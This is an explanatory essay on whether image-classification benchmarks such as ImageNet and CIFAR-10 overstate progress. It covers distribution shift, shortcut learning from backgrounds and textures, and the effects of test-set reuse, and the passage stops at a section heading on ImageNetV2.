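# Distribution shift robustness as a measure of progress in computer vision

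## What would it mean for a vision benchmark to overstate progress?

Computer vision is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with extracting information from images. One of its most studied tasks is image classification, which means naming the object in a photograph. Researchers compare systems for this task by running them on benchmarks.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a benchmark into four parts: a learning problem (what goes in and what should come out), a dataset split into a training set and a test set, a metric that turns a model's answers into a number, and a leaderboard that publicly ranks models by their score on the same fixed test set. In MNIST, an old and easy benchmark, the problem is to identify a handwritten digit from 0 to 9 in a small grayscale image. The metric is accuracy, the share of test images that a model gets right.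 Current methods reach about 99.87%, so researchers regard MNIST as solved. Papers with Code hosted some 1,500 leaderboards before it shut down in July 2025 (Coursera, *Papers With Code*), and Niels (2026) announced the site's revival the following May in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*.

In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two of the founders of AI research, set a group of students to build a large part of a visual system in one summer. Researchers kept failing to deliver on promises of this kind, and DARPA, the US defense agency that paid for much of the work, needed a way to tell whether anything had improved. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace the modern benchmark to the agency's solution in the late 1980s: a concrete problem, public training data, and a score on data held back from the competitors. Since then, "progress" has often meant beating the previous score. Whether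 a higher score also means progress at recognizing things in pictures depends on what the score estimates.

### What a test score estimates

A model with enough capacity can store every training image along with its label. It then scores 100% on the training set but may be useless on any other photograph, so it has to be tested on images that played no part in training. This works for the same reason an opinion poll does. Suppose the test images are *n* random draws from a large population of labeled images. The model's accuracy on them is an estimate of its true accuracy *p* on the whole population, which nobody can measure directly, and the typical error of that estimate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 10,000 images this is at most half a percentage point, and *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) accordingly puts the 95% confidence interval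 for a test set of that size at no more than one point either way.

This depends on three conditions, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka. First, there must be enough test images, which is easy to arrange. Second, the model must be independent of those images. This is doubtful for any famous test set, because researchers choose their designs year after year by the scores on it. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that such reuse appears to void the statistical guarantee. Third, the images must be independent draws from one distribution, meaning one population with fixed frequencies of every kind of image and label.

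When researchers draw the test images in the same way as the training images, they have an in-distribution test set, and accuracy on it is a good estimate of accuracy on further images from the same source. It doesn't give even a loose bound on accuracy for images from anywhere else. The online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* illustrates this with an extreme case in its chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, where the photographs of cats and dogs stay exactly the same but everyone swaps the two words. A classifier that was right 95% of the time is now right 5% of the time, and nothing in the photographs could have predicted the change. Real changes are milder, but any claim about accuracy on other data still needs either an assumption about how those data resemble the old data or a test on the new data.

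### ImageNet

For most of the 2010s, the field's main benchmark was ImageNet, a database of about 14 million web photographs sorted under 21,841 concepts. From 2010 its makers ran a yearly contest on part of it. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version that became standard, which had 1,000 categories (120 of them dog breeds), 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images for checking models during development, and 100,000 test images whose labels the organizers kept secret. Most papers report accuracy on the validation images, whose labels are public, so "the ImageNet test set" usually means those. The contest used top-5 error, which counts a mistake only when none of a model's five guesses matches the label. Top-1 accuracy, now the more familiar measure, allows only one guess. In 2012 a deep convolutional neural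 network from the University of Toronto, later known as AlexNet, achieved a top-5 error of 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the next best team. Such networks learn visual features from the training images, whereas earlier entries had relied largely on features that people designed. Within two years almost every team used one. The best top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and researchers took this as progress in image classification generally.

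Some of ImageNet's labels are wrong, and researchers are still correcting them. The corrections improve estimates of accuracy on ImageNet-like photographs, but not on other photographs. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), itself a relabeling project, warns that a cleaner benchmark may lead to unwarranted confidence, because distribution shift still limits what the results mean.

### Distribution shift

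Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is tested or used on. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define it as any difference between training and test in P(*x*, *y*), the probability of meeting image *x* together with label *y*. They wrote partly to standardize the vocabulary, having found half a dozen names for this idea and contradictory definitions of its types. They distinguish the main types by which part of P(*x*, *y*) changes.

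In covariate shift, the distribution of images changes but the correct label for any given image does not. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a cat and dog classifier trained on photographs and tested on cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so a perfect classifier would be just as accurate on the cartoons. An actual model loses accuracy because it was trained only to be right on photographs, and many rules that work on photographs, such as relying on fur texture or on a shortcut like the sofa in the background, fail on drawings.

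The frequencies of the classes may change while the images within each class look the same. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this prior probability shift, and others call it label shift. For example, a benchmark may have 1,000 images of each of 1,000 categories, but people photograph their dinners far more often than any one obscure dog breed. This kind of shift can change a model's accuracy even though the model stays the same. A model that is right on 95% of the images in one class and 60% in another scores 77.5% on an even mixture of the two, but 63.5% when nine in ten images come from the harder class.

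In concept shift, the relationship between image and label changes. Dive into Deep Learning illustrates this with American names for soft drinks, which vary by region. In an image dataset, the same photograph of a fizzy drink would be correctly labeled "soda" in one state and "pop" in another. Knowing more about what drinks look like doesn't help a model choose between the two, so someone has to collect new labels.

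A new set of photographs seldom isolates one of these types of shift. It will probably have different lighting and backgrounds, somewhat different class frequencies, and annotators who distinguish similar classes, such as cups and mugs, differently. The types are most useful for identifying possible causes of a drop in accuracy.

A second distinction is between two kinds of shifted test set. A shifted test set keeps the same task, but its images were collected or altered differently from the training images. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift synthetic if it modifies existing images to test robustness. Synthetic shifts include blur, noise, simulated fog or snow, heavy compression, painterly restyling, and adversarial examples, which are images with tiny pixel changes that an algorithm has found to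 make the classifier fail. A natural shift uses unmodified photographs from another source. Their examples include ImageNetV2, a later repetition of ImageNet's own collection procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes and shares 113 categories with ImageNet.

Synthetic shifts are convenient because an experimenter can define them exactly, apply them to any image, adjust their strength, and usually keep the original label, since a slight blur doesn't change what the image shows. With a natural shift, nobody can write down what changed, and people have to check the labels again. Taori and colleagues therefore used only natural test sets that humans had carefully reviewed, so that an ideal classifier would have no substantial drop in accuracy between the old images and the new. Natural shifts are worth the extra work because differences in scene, lighting and type of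 object occur when a model is in use, and robustness to artificial blur may not carry over to them.

ImageNet-A is an awkward case for the distinction between the two kinds of shift. It consists of ordinary web photographs selected because one network, a ResNet-50, misclassified them. The shift counts as natural because the photographs are unmodified, but that network's very low score on them is a result of the selection. A low score on a shifted test set therefore does not necessarily measure how well a model would perform in the world.

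### Three claims in one phrase

"The leaderboard overstates progress" can mean at least three things. The absolute scores could be too high, so that a model with 90% on the leaderboard gets less than 90% on the data someone cares about. The gains between models could be too large, so that a ten-point improvement on the leaderboard is a smaller improvement on other data. Or the ranking could be wrong, so that the model in first place is not the best one for other data. People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

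In a hypothetical example, three models classify kitchen objects. The in-distribution test set consists of tidy web photographs, and the shifted test set consists of snapshots from cluttered kitchens.

| Model | In-distribution accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 50% |
| B | 80% | 60% |
| C | 90% | 70% |

Each model's leaderboard score is 20 points higher than its score in cluttered kitchens. But each model scores ten points higher than the previous one in both columns, so the order is the same. The leaderboard figure misleads someone who wants to know whether C would be reliable in a real kitchen, but not someone who wants to know whether the field improved between A and C, or which of the three to choose.

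What matters for the second and third claims is how the gap behaves. Let *s* be a model's in-distribution accuracy, *t* its shifted accuracy, and *g* = *s* − *t* the gap between them. Then for models B and C

*t*(C) − *t*(B) = [*s*(C) − *s*(B)] − [*g*(C) − *g*(B)].

The gain on the shifted test set equals the gain on the leaderboard minus the growth in the gap. If both models have the same gap, however large, the leaderboard gain is accurate. If C had scored 62% in the cluttered kitchens, its gap would be 28 points and its lead over B would shrink from ten points to two, so the leaderboard would overstate the gain but still rank the models correctly. The ranking flips only if the gap grows by more than the whole leaderboard lead. With C at 57%, the gap grows by 13 points, which exceeds the ten-point lead and puts B ahead. A wrong ranking therefore always involves an overstated gain, but an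 absolute score can be too high without either error. The gap can also shrink from older models to newer ones, in which case the leaderboard understates the gain.

Whether the leaderboard overstated the gain from B to C depends on how the gain is measured, and no fact about the models settles which measure to use. C improves on B by 10 percentage points in both columns of the table. But C makes half as many mistakes as B on the tidy photographs (10% against 20%) and three quarters as many in the cluttered kitchens (30% against 40%), so the relative reduction in mistakes is larger on the tidy photographs.

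When Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set using the original procedure, every model they tried did worse on it, by 11 to 14 percentage points for most of the range. The order of the models hardly changed, and each additional point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. The old test set therefore overstated absolute accuracy but ranked the models reliably and, if anything, understated the gains. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, argues more generally that benchmarks are good for ranking models, because rankings carry over from one dataset to another to a surprising degree, while accuracy figures do not. He makes this argument in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

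That lesson has limits. *BioBench* (2025) tested 46 pretrained vision models on nine tasks with scientific images from biology. The rank correlation between the models' ImageNet scores and their scores on these tasks was only 0.55, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. In about 22% of pairs, the model with the higher ImageNet score did worse on the biology tasks. Among models scoring above 75% on ImageNet, which a biologist would presumably choose from, this happened in 30% of pairs.

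## Do models succeed by using correlations in the dataset, and is that a fault?

A model's accuracy may fail to carry over to other images because the model has learned something about the dataset instead of the objects in it. If nearly every cow in a training set stands on grass, then "green at the bottom means cow" is a good rule, and it also scores well on the in-distribution test set, where the cows stand on grass too. A correlation like this, which holds in some data but fails in other data that matter, is called a spurious correlation, and a decision rule that relies on one is called a shortcut. An in-distribution test set can't expose shortcuts because it contains the same correlations as the training set, so researchers had to change the data to find them.

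### Telling datasets apart

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros tested whether a computer could tell which dataset a photograph came from. This would be close to impossible if every dataset were a fair sample of the visual world. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of twelve datasets, including ImageNet. It correctly identified the source of about 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing. Some of this is unsurprising, since some datasets specialized in whole scenes and others in single objects. So they repeated the test using only cars cropped from images in five datasets, and the classifier was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The cars differed between datasets. Caltech-101 mostly had cars seen from the side, for example, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

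Their second experiment is more relevant to leaderboards. They trained car classifiers on each of six datasets and tested every classifier on all six. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures with cars above those without. The mean score was 53.4% when training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5% when they came from different ones. Each test set counts equally in both means, so differences in test set difficulty don't explain the drop. The size of the drop varied a lot between training datasets. The classifier trained on Caltech-101 fell from 96.9% to 26.7%, while the one trained on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark of more varied scenes, fell only from 35.2% to 32.6%.

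One cause was the choice of images without cars. When Torralba and Efros tested car detectors on cars from their own dataset but took the images without cars from all six datasets, performance fell by about 20% on three of the most popular datasets. The detectors had partly learned to tell cars from the particular other things in their own dataset.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the guessing game with modern networks and much larger collections: YFCC (100 million photographs from Flickr), CC (12 million captioned images from the web) and DataComp (a billion images from a public archive of web pages). A network trained on a million images from each collection identified the source of new images with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who had unlimited time to browse labeled examples, averaged 45.4%. Liu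 and He ruled out memorization by splitting one collection at random into three fake datasets and showing that a network trained to tell them apart did no better than chance on new images. To test whether the network relied only on invisible technical traces, such as those left by file compression, they blurred, shrank, recolored or added noise to all the images. Accuracy stayed above 75% in all but the harshest of eight conditions, and they concluded that the network was using more than such traces.

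That conclusion now looks doubtful. Liu and He had found that a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4% accuracy. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) thought it odd that such a small model could beat people at a task that supposedly required understanding pictures. They noticed that the three collections store images at different sizes. Images must be resized to a common size before a network can use them, and resizing leaves faint traces that depend on the original size. To isolate those traces, they shrank each image, enlarged it again, and kept only the difference from the original. Networks trained on these differences alone reached 88–89%, higher than the same networks scored on the actual pictures. They also made 1,000 meaningless patterns of 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp. Three networks trained on the real collections each assigned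 between 746 and 831 of the patterns to DataComp.

Saleknia and Sabokrou then sorted the images by content, without using the dataset labels, and the groups matched the datasets only 47% of the time. This probably understates how much the content differs, because sorting picks up the largest differences among images, perhaps between people and products, and these needn't be the ones that separate the datasets. A simple classifier trained with the dataset labels on the same content features reached 67%, although some technical traces may have survived in those features. The collections do seem to differ in what they show, but the network's 84.7% accuracy doesn't measure by how much, because the network relied at least partly on technical traces.

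### New places and new backgrounds

The guessing game shows that datasets have recognizable signatures, but not that a model trained to recognize objects uses them. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) came closer to testing this with camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild to take pictures when triggered by heat or motion. A camera trap stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the shot. They used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained a network on images from ten locations, then tested it on images taken at those ten on other days and on images from nine new locations. The network misclassified 19.06% of the animals at familiar locations and 41.04% at new ones. Both sets of locations had the same species in a similar overall mix, so the mix of species probably doesn't explain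 the difference.

Cropping the pictures to the animal cut the gap in error between familiar and new locations from 22 points to 11, so the surroundings seem to matter a good deal. But the error at new locations was still more than twice as high, at 19.56% against 8.14%. Crops still include some ground, and lighting and camera type also vary from place to place, so the study is better evidence that accuracy fails to carry over than of why. Beery and colleagues also used only one classification network, so their classification results are evidence only about absolute scores and can't show whether leaderboard gains or rankings would have carried over.

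Swapping backgrounds isolates the cause better. *Noise or Signal* (2020) altered images from a reduced version of ImageNet. One test set places each object on a background that fits its class, and another uses random backgrounds that carry no information about the label. Both sets have the same traces of image editing, so the difference in accuracy between them, which the paper calls the BG-Gap, measures how much a classifier depends on a fitting background. Classifiers made mistakes because of mismatched backgrounds, and they could also classify images from the background alone.

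The effect can be very large if a dataset ties objects tightly to backgrounds. Spawrious is an artificial dataset in which each dog breed has its own kind of background in training and a different kind in testing. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, trained a modern convolutional network on whole images from it and got 37.9% accuracy, though this varied a lot between saved versions of the network. Training and testing on crops of the dog gave 94.3%.

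Some shortcuts are much harder to notice than a lawn or a beach. In 2018 Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals, then mapped which parts of the image influenced its output. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, recount that the network had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in a corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, so it helps identify the hospital. When pneumonia is more common at one hospital than another, knowing the hospital helps predict the diagnosis. New X-rays from the same three hospitals contain the same tokens, so a network that uses them scores better on an in-distribution test set.

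### Texture and shape

The best-known claim about how image classifiers go wrong is that they favor texture over shape. Texture, unlike a background, is a property of the object itself. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, 2018) used an algorithm that repaints one image in the texture of another to make pictures such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed 1,280 of these to people and to four convolutional networks (CNNs). Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network of the period, chose it 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks between 17% and 43%.

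The architecture doesn't force networks to rely on texture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose shape over texture 81% of the time. Training on ordinary ImageNet does little to encourage the use of shape. A network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects, still reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 10.0% on the repainted version.

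Researchers still dispute how to interpret the cat with elephant skin. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture often covers the background as well as the object, which makes it the stronger signal. They also argue that a conflict between two cues shows which one a model follows, but not which one it needs for an ordinary photograph, so they removed one cue at a time. When they smoothed away texture, ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy. When they destroyed local shape by cutting the pictures into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the pieces, ResNet-50 kept 28%, the same architecture with a more modern training recipe kept 62%, and people kept 76%.

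But shuffling may do more damage than smoothing. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, estimated the damage from an alteration by measuring how much harder it became to tell the categories apart using a fixed set of hand-designed image features. At equal estimated damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which removes texture, than from warping, which disturbs shape. However, blurring also weakens contours, and both alterations differ from the ones Burgert and colleagues used on people and networks, so this result doesn't cleanly reverse the earlier finding.

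The original pictures have problems too. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked people to name the textures in them and found little agreement (0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They also object to reporting only the proportion of shape answers. A model that identifies the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that manages 80% and 20%, though the second is far better at recognizing both.

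The strong claim that ImageNet networks recognize textures instead of shapes has not held up well. Older networks such as ResNet-50 do seem to have depended on local detail much more than people do, and different training seems to change this. It is also unclear whether texture is a shortcut at all, since elephants have elephant skin in nearly every setting and the correlation fails only if a model has to deal with things like drawings and statues.

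### Why training finds shortcuts

A model may use the background because it adds information when the object is hard to make out, or because it is simpler to learn than the object. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) showed that standard training, which minimizes average error on the training set with no special measure for robustness, picks up shortcuts even when neither reason applies.

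They studied tasks that ought to be easy. Take cows (label +1) and camels (label −1). The shape features *x*ₛₕ determine the label perfectly, and a straight boundary separates the two classes. The background *x*_bg is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and it matches the label in a proportion *p* of the training images, say 90%. A linear classifier computes a score

**w**·*x*ₛₕ + *w*_bg·*x*_bg + *b*

and answers "cow" if the score is positive. It doesn't need the background, so the robust choice is *w*_bg = 0. Nagarajan and colleagues found two reasons why training doesn't arrive there.

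One is a geometric skew. With enough training time, a linear classifier of this kind tends toward the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the classes, which is the same as finding the smallest weights that give every training image a score of at least 1 on the correct side. In experiments with handwritten digits and small photographs, a classifier that used only the true features needed larger weights as the training set grew, probably because a larger set contains more odd examples. The background is misleading in only a minority of images, the cows on sand and camels on grass, so small shape weights are enough to classify them. The background can help with all the rest. Using some of each takes less total weight than classifying every image by shape alone, so the widest-margin classifier uses both.

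Let *r* be the size of the shape weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the size needed for the whole training set. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that

1 − 2√*r* ≤ *w*_bg ≤ 1/*r* − 1.

If *r* is 0.04, the background weight is at least 0.6. Moving a cow from grass to sand then lowers its score by at least 1.2, so the model classifies a cow that scored only the required 1 on grass as a camel on sand. As the correlation weakens, the minority grows, *r* approaches 1, and the upper bound forces the background weight toward 0.

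The other reason is a statistical skew, which comes from stopping training after a finite time. At the start, all images contribute about equally to each adjustment of the weights. Images with a matching background push *w*_bg up and the others push it down, for a net push proportional to 2*p* − 1, which is 0.8 when 90% of backgrounds match and zero when half do. Later adjustments should undo this, but they are tiny because the classifier by then gets almost every image right. The background's influence relative to that of shape shrinks only as 1/ln *t*, where *t* is training time, so halving it requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

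To test whether this happens in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a training set with two copies of each image, adding a helpful feature to one and a misleading feature to the other. They then duplicated the helpful copies until they outnumbered the misleading ones ten to one. Duplicates don't move the widest-margin boundary, so any change had to come from the statistical skew. Networks trained on the skewed set lost more accuracy when the correlation changed than those trained on the balanced set.

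The proofs cover only linear classifiers, and large networks surely fail in other ways too. Still, the proofs show that a model may rely on the background even when it could have learned the object, and that making the objects in a dataset easy to recognize doesn't protect a model from shortcuts.

### Whether using context is a fault

Beery and colleagues open their paper with pictures of cows that a commercial image tagger handled well in a pasture and badly on a beach. Many researchers take this as proof that a system that can't recognize a cow without grass hasn't learned what a cow is. They think its correct answers in pastures are right for the wrong reason, but still count fully toward its leaderboard score.

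Janouskova and colleagues argue against treating every link between object and background as harmful. Fungus species grow in particular environments, so the ground around a mushroom is evidence about its species. A bear with its face half hidden is easier to identify if the surroundings are visible. People use context too. Beery and colleagues mention that when biologists can't identify an animal in a camera-trap frame, they look at the other frames in the sequence.

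Janouskova and colleagues measured how context affects accuracy by using a detector to find the object in each image, then comparing accuracy on the whole image with accuracy on a crop of the object. They tested SigLIP2, a vision-language model, which learns from images paired with text, and a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. SigLIP2 classified images zero-shot, matching them to written class names without training on ImageNet's training set.

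| Test set | ImageNet network, whole image | ImageNet network, crop | SigLIP2, whole image | SigLIP2, crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 82.4% | 82.2% | 82.1% | 77.2% |
| Hard ImageNet (strong link between object and background) | 81.3% | 76.4% | 74.4% | 57.3% |
| ImageNet-A (shifted) | 10.4% | 30.0% | 60.9% | 64.6% |
| ObjectNet (shifted) | 25.7% | 39.3% | 60.7% | 59.4% |

Removing the background barely lowered the ImageNet network's accuracy on the usual test set and greatly raised it on the two shifted ones. SigLIP2 lost accuracy on three of the four test sets. Cropping also enlarges the object, however, so these figures don't isolate the effect of context. Cropping to the center of each picture, without locating the object, raised the ImageNet network to 37.5% on ObjectNet, which is most of the gain. It reached only 13.8% on ImageNet-A this way, so locating the object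 did matter there. Much of the loss on Hard ImageNet occurred because the detector sometimes picked the wrong thing.

An earlier study by Taesiri and colleagues, which Janouskova and colleagues describe, gives better evidence that context helps. It used the correct object boxes supplied with the dataset, so detector mistakes did not affect the results. A network trained only on backgrounds correctly classified nearly 75% of the images that a network trained only on objects got wrong.

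A model can also use both the object and its background. Janouskova and colleagues computed one prediction from the crop and one from the whole image, and kept the more confident of the two after adjusting for how clearly the crop showed an object. For SigLIP2, this beat the whole image alone on ImageNet (82.4%), ImageNet-A (65.9%) and ObjectNet (64.0%), but not on Hard ImageNet. They acknowledge that some of the improvement comes from combining two predictions. On Spawrious, where the background is misleading, using the whole image as well as the crop reduced the ImageNet-style network's accuracy from 94.3% to 83.0%.

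Part of this disagreement is about what "spurious" means. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither thing causes the other. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which vary together because both depend on the moon. That correlation is spurious by this definition, but anyone could use it to predict the tide. Bell and Wang closely read 65 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts, and found that very few relied on a causal definition. They identified four other standards in the literature. A correlation may count as spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, because it fails to generalize to new data, because a person wouldn't use it, or because using it is socially or ethically harmful.

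There are four objections to relying on the metal token in the X-rays. It has nothing to do with lungs, it can mislead at a fourth hospital, no doctor would diagnose pneumonia from it, and a wrong diagnosis can hurt someone. The example is convincing because all four apply, but that makes it a poor guide to harder cases, where only some do. The ground around a mushroom is relevant, and a person would look at it. It is misleading only where the species grows somewhere unusual. Using it may be acceptable to someone who wants correct identifications, but not to someone who wants models to recognize objects as such. Harm is a separate question, because a correlation can hold everywhere and still be one that nobody should want a model to act on.

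If the aim is accuracy, whether using a correlation is a fault depends on how often it holds where the model will be used. Suppose one model uses context and is right on 95% of images whose background fits the object and on 60% of the others. A second model ignores the background and is right on 88% of both. If a proportion *q* of images have a fitting background, the first model's accuracy is 95*q* + 60(1 − *q*) percent, which exceeds 88% only when *q* is above 0.8. On a test set where 95% of backgrounds fit, the first model scores 93% and ranks above the second. Where only half fit, it scores 77.5% and ranks below. So a shortcut can make a ranking wrong as well as inflate a score, though whether the order of real models changes in this way is an empirical question.

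By this reasoning, an ecologist can let a model learn the backgrounds of ten cameras only if the same cameras will keep running in the same places. Even then, the ecologist should be careful, because vegetation and animals change with the seasons. Beery and colleagues found that these changes made the task harder when they split the images at a single date, so they mixed training and test days. The usual test set doesn't reveal this problem, because its *q* is the same as the training set's. To estimate *q* for the place and time of use, someone has to collect images from then and there and count.

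## Did years of reusing the same test sets inflate the scores?

Test-set reuse, the practice of choosing designs year after year by their scores on the same images, can inflate those scores even if nobody cheats. Suppose 100 groups each submit a model with a true accuracy of 80%, and the test set has 10,000 images. Luck typically moves each score by about 0.4 points, so if the models' mistakes are unrelated, the best of the 100 will score about 81%. If everyone then builds on the winner and submits another 100 variations, the gains from luck can accumulate.

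By 2018, researchers had been competing on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark, for almost a decade. They needed new test sets, made the same way as the old ones, to find out how much of the progress was this kind of luck.

### Rebuilding the test sets

CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 color images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. Its makers took them from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million web images filed under about 75,000 search keywords, and paid students to pick out suitable ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, repeated these steps to build a new test set. They looked up every CIFAR-10 image in Tiny Images to find its keyword, and kept the 25 most common keywords for each class. The most common airplane keyword was "stealth bomber", so a test set of ordinary airliners would not have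 matched the original. One author then did the students' job, choosing about 9,000 candidates from the Tiny Images pictures not already in CIFAR-10, and another checked the choices, as the original researchers had checked the students' work. From what remained they sampled about 2,000 images in the same mix of keywords as CIFAR-10, and removed near-copies of old images. They ran no classifier on the new images until the set was complete.

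For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues went back to the photo-sharing site Flickr for photographs uploaded at around the same time as the originals. Like ImageNet's makers, they hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 candidate images for one class and clicked on those that showed it. At least ten workers judged each image, and the proportion who clicked on it is its selection frequency. The grids also included some of ImageNet's validation images, which gave selection frequencies for the old test set. For each class, the researchers sampled ten new images whose selection frequencies were spread in the same way as those of the old images. The resulting 10,000 images make up ImageNetV2.

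Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Benchmark | Model | Old test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG, a standard network | 93.0% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152, a standard network | 78.3% | 67.0% |
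| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

In top-5 accuracy, the best ImageNet model of 2018 fell from 96% to 90%, roughly the level of the winners five years earlier. Straight lines summarize the results well:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

The 95% confidence intervals for the slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19, so both are clearly above one.

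### Three gaps and a slope

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Let *S* be the old test set and *D* the population of images it came from, and let *S*′ and *D*′ be the new test set and its population. Then

acc(*S*) − acc(*S*′) = [acc(*S*) − acc(*D*)] + [acc(*D*) − acc(*D*′)] + [acc(*D*′) − acc(*S*′)].

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which tuning on the old test set has inflated the score. The second is the distribution gap, which arises if the new population is harder for the model despite the care taken to match the old one. The third is the sampling gap, which comes from random variation in which images were drawn for the new test set. With 10,000 images, the sampling gap is at most two points at 99.99% confidence, so it can't explain an 11-point drop.

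Nobody can measure acc(*D*), so we can't separate the other two gaps using a single model's drop, but we can by comparing how the drop changes across a series of models. Later models score higher and have more rounds of selection on the old test set behind them. If reuse inflated the scores, the adaptivity gap should therefore grow as the old score rises, and that part of the improvement won't carry over to new images. For example, if the field gains ten points on the old test set and three of them come from fitting chance features of that set, it gains only seven on the new one, so the slope of new scores against old scores is 0.7. If all ten points came from fitting chance features, the slope would be zero.

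Let Δ*s* be the difference between two models' old scores, and let Δ*a* and Δ*d* be the differences between their adaptivity gaps and between their distribution gaps. Ignoring sampling luck,

slope = 1 − (Δ*a* + Δ*d*)/Δ*s*.

A slope above one means the two gaps together shrank as scores rose, whereas reuse should have made the first gap grow. Recht and colleagues concluded that the distribution gap caused most of the drop. They acknowledged that reuse could still have inflated every score by the same amount, which wouldn't affect the slope.

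There is another loophole. If the distribution gap shrinks fast enough, it can hide a growing adaptivity gap, and it probably does shrink, because a model that gets nearly everything right has little left to lose. Recht and colleagues offer a simple mathematical picture that helps here. Every image has a difficulty, every model has a skill *k*, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them. If difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model's accuracy is

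Φ((*k* − μ)/√(σ² + 1)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, the number inside Φ falls by the same amount for every model. Between two fairly accurate models, however, the weaker one loses more percentage points, which produces a slope above one.

The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation closely. Applying the inverse of Φ to the accuracies in the table gives a fall of 0.45 for the best model, 0.44 for VGG and 0.45 for random features. A uniform increase in difficulty is therefore enough to produce the slope of 1.7, and the better models show no extra loss that reuse would have to explain. On ImageNet the fall is 0.31 for AlexNet and 0.36 for the best model. Reuse would also produce a larger fall for the better model, but the difference is only about 1.5 points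 of accuracy, not much more than the margin of error.

Another experiment by Recht and colleagues tested whether reuse had inflated all scores equally. They divided CIFAR-10's training set into fifths and, for each fifth, trained on the other four plus the old test set, then measured accuracy on the fifth they had held out. If years of tuning had inflated accuracy specifically on the old test images, accuracy on the held-out fifths should have been lower. It was about the same or slightly higher: 93.5–94.0% for a VGG network that scored 93.6% on the usual test set, and 97.2–97.4% for a stronger network that scored 97.1%. Researchers often tune on parts of the training set too, so the held-out images weren't entirely fresh, but an inflation of several points would probably have shown up.

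Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why so much reuse did so little harm, but have little evidence to choose between them. The first is that the research community may behave a little like a competition that limits what competitors learn from the test set, for example by announcing only clear improvements. Blum and Hardt had already proved that such a competition can safely evaluate a great many models. The second is that the models may be too similar for selection to inflate scores much. The hundred models at the start of this section made unrelated mistakes, but real networks tend to fail on the same images, so luck accounts for less of the difference between their scores.

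### How ImageNetV2 became harder

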